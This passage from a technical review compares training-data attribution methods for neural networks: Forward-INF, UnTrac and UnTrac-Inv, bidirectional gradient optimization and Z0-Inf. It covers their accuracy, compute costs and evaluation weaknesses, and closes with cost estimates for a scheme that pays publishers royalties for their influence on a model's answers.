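The researchers tested how well each method finds duplicates by using training images as queries and checking whether the same image got the highest score. On CIFAR-10, Forward-INF always found it, in 0.3 minutes per query. Influence functions with 1,000 LiSSA steps found it 45% of the time and took 15 minutes per query. With 10,000 steps they never found it, which the researchers attribute to instability. TracIn found it at most 6% of the time. The test is close to circular for Forward-INF, which raises the loss on the query image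 and then looks for the training image whose loss rose most. It also used only 20 images, some of which were used for tuning.

A test on language is more informative about speed. The task was to find, within a fixed time, the training texts that state the same fact as a query. Forward-INF processed 1,306 items a minute and TracIn processed 308, although TracIn used the gradient of only one layer. With 15,000 candidates, the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when a correct text always comes first, was 0.21 for Forward-INF and 0.17 for TracIn.

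*Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) describes a method for image generators that keeps a training-data term while unlearning a generated item. This term restores some of the pull towards θ* that Forward-INF omits, and so brings the query-side method closer to the simulation.

### Unlearning whole datasets

*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) tests two methods for estimating influence. UnTrac runs gradient ascent on one training dataset and measures the change in test loss. UnTrac-Inv works in the reverse direction, running gradient ascent on the test set and measuring the change in loss on each training dataset.

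The ground truth comes from pretraining a 125-million-parameter language model on eight text collections, then retraining it for the same number of steps, leaving out one collection at a time. The table gives the Pearson correlation between estimated and actual effects when the collections were equal in size.

| Method | Toxic text | Biased text | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnTrac | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
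| UnTrac-Inv | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| TracIn | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Gradient dot product | −0.12 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Influence function, LiSSA | −0.04 | 0.39 | −0.18 |

Unlearning did better overall, but eight collections are very few for estimating a correlation. Isonuma and Titov chose their settings using the toxic-text results and ran LiSSA for only ten iterations. When the collections differed in size, UnTrac-Inv's correlation on biased text fell to 0.28.

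Excluding evaluation, UnTrac took about four hours to unlearn each training collection, and UnTrac-Inv took about 30 minutes to unlearn each test set. For eight collections and three test sets, the totals are about 32 hours for UnTrac and 1.5 hours for UnTrac-Inv. With eight collections, the two methods would take the same total time at 64 test sets. They would break even at eight if each run took equally long, but their settings were very different. UnTrac took 10,000 steps with one sequence per step, while UnTrac-Inv took five steps with 256 sequences per step. More steps made UnTrac-Inv worse after the first few passes, so its advantage in running time depends on stopping early.

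UnTrac's poor result with plain stochastic gradient steps may be due to a learning rate that was too small. On toxic text, its correlation was 0.42 with Adam but −0.15 with plain steps, and Isonuma and Titov used a learning rate of 0.00005 for both. At that rate, 10,000 plain steps give a training time of only 0.5, which is too short for curvature to matter in most directions. The score should therefore be close to a gradient dot product, and its correlation of −0.15 is close to the dot product's −0.12 in the table. A fairer test would tune the learning rate for each optimiser.

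### Ascent and descent on one answer

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* uses a generated passage as each query and takes ten ascent steps and ten descent steps on it. Comparing a training text's loss under the two resulting models cancels the first-order effect of the passage's curvature, much as the two-run simulation does for b. But the method ranks texts by the absolute difference in loss, so the ranking mixes helpful texts with harmful ones.

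The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia abstracts and on Project Gutenberg books. In the main test, they updated the model once on the highest-ranked texts and measured the relative change in the passage's likelihood. For the top ten Wikipedia texts, the change was 78% when the ranking used both ascent and descent, and 59% when it used ascent alone. It was 57% for texts chosen by BM25, a keyword search, and 9% for random texts. BM25 did better when the test used only the top text.

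Because this test measures the effect of one gradient step, it favours methods that find texts with large, aligned gradients. The researchers also retrained the book model without the top 20, 50 or 100 texts for each of four passages. Removing the texts chosen by their method raised the loss more than removing those chosen by the baselines. This retraining test is better evidence, but it covers only four passages.

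According to the paper, two full passes over the training corpus would be impractical for industrial models. Even for the Wikipedia corpus, which has 230 million tokens, each query requires processing 460 million tokens.

### Scoring from checkpoint losses

Kokhlikyan, Chaudhuri and Mahloujifar (2025), in *Z0-Inf*, avoid gradients entirely. Suppose an example's loss changes by Δℓ between two saved checkpoints that differ by the vector Δθ. They replace the example's gradient with

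Δℓ · Δθ / ‖Δθ‖²

which is the shortest vector that accounts for the change. The score adds up dot products of these vectors for b and q, using several nearby checkpoints to make each vector more reliable. With a single pair of checkpoints, it reduces to Δℓ_b Δℓ_q / ‖Δθ‖². If the two losses fell by 0.2 and 0.3 and the checkpoints are 0.5 apart, the score is 0.24.

This means each query takes very little compute. For language models, it needs one forward pass at each of 10 to 15 checkpoints, regardless of the number of training examples. The method stores one loss per example per checkpoint, plus the dot products between checkpoints.

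The saving makes the influence estimates less detailed. With one pair of checkpoints, the method ranks the training examples in the same order, or its exact reverse, for every query. With 15 checkpoints, each example's scores depend on only 14 loss differences, so the method can represent at most 14 independent patterns of influence. It also approximates TracIn, which doesn't use an inverse Hessian.

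Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on three datasets, using 100 runs on random 70% subsets as the reference. The method predicted an example's effect on its own loss well, but not its effect on other examples. On grade-school maths problems, its LDS was 0.009 and TracIn's was 0.0003, both effectively zero. The scores were low partly because the reference was unreliable, since effects estimated from two separate halves of the retrained models agreed poorly with each other.

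### Does the royalty case work?

If a model's owner pays a few publishers for their influence on many answers, as Ma and Nyarko envisage, simulating the publishers has a large advantage. Gradients add, so one simulation can cover all of a publisher's articles.

In an example with 100 publishers of 10,000 articles each, every simulation step samples 64 of one publisher's articles along with the 64 ordinary training texts. Simulating one publisher takes the equivalent of about 154,000 forward passes, so all 100 take 15.4 million, and each query then takes another 200. Simulating a query instead takes the equivalent of 78,000 forward passes, plus two million to run every article through both altered models. Simulating the publishers takes less total computation from the eighth query on, and about 10,000 times less over a million queries.

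Calculating a royalty may not require a score for every query. If the payment is proportional to a publisher's total influence over a month, a random sample of queries is enough to estimate it. With 10,000 sampled queries, the standard error of the average is 1% of the standard deviation across queries, whether the model served a million queries that month or a billion. Simulating the gradient steps for each publisher and evaluating the sampled queries takes 17.4 million forward passes.

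Simulating from the query side takes even less compute. The score is linear in g_q, so the total over all queries equals the score for one combined query whose output is the sum of theirs. A single simulation that samples 64 queries at each step, followed by two forward passes on every article, gives the totals for all 100 publishers. This takes about 2.15 million forward passes, an eighth as many, and stores only one vector. So having many queries is not in itself a reason to simulate the publishers.

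The publisher-side method is worth the compute when the contract requires separate scores for each answer, as it would if the owner splits each answer's revenue among the publishers, pays only for positive contributions, or lets publishers audit individual answers. With many publishers, the owner should then use the query gradient for the readout, unless the serving system can't compute one. Every new version of the model needs new simulations, so the relevant number of queries is the number served between updates.
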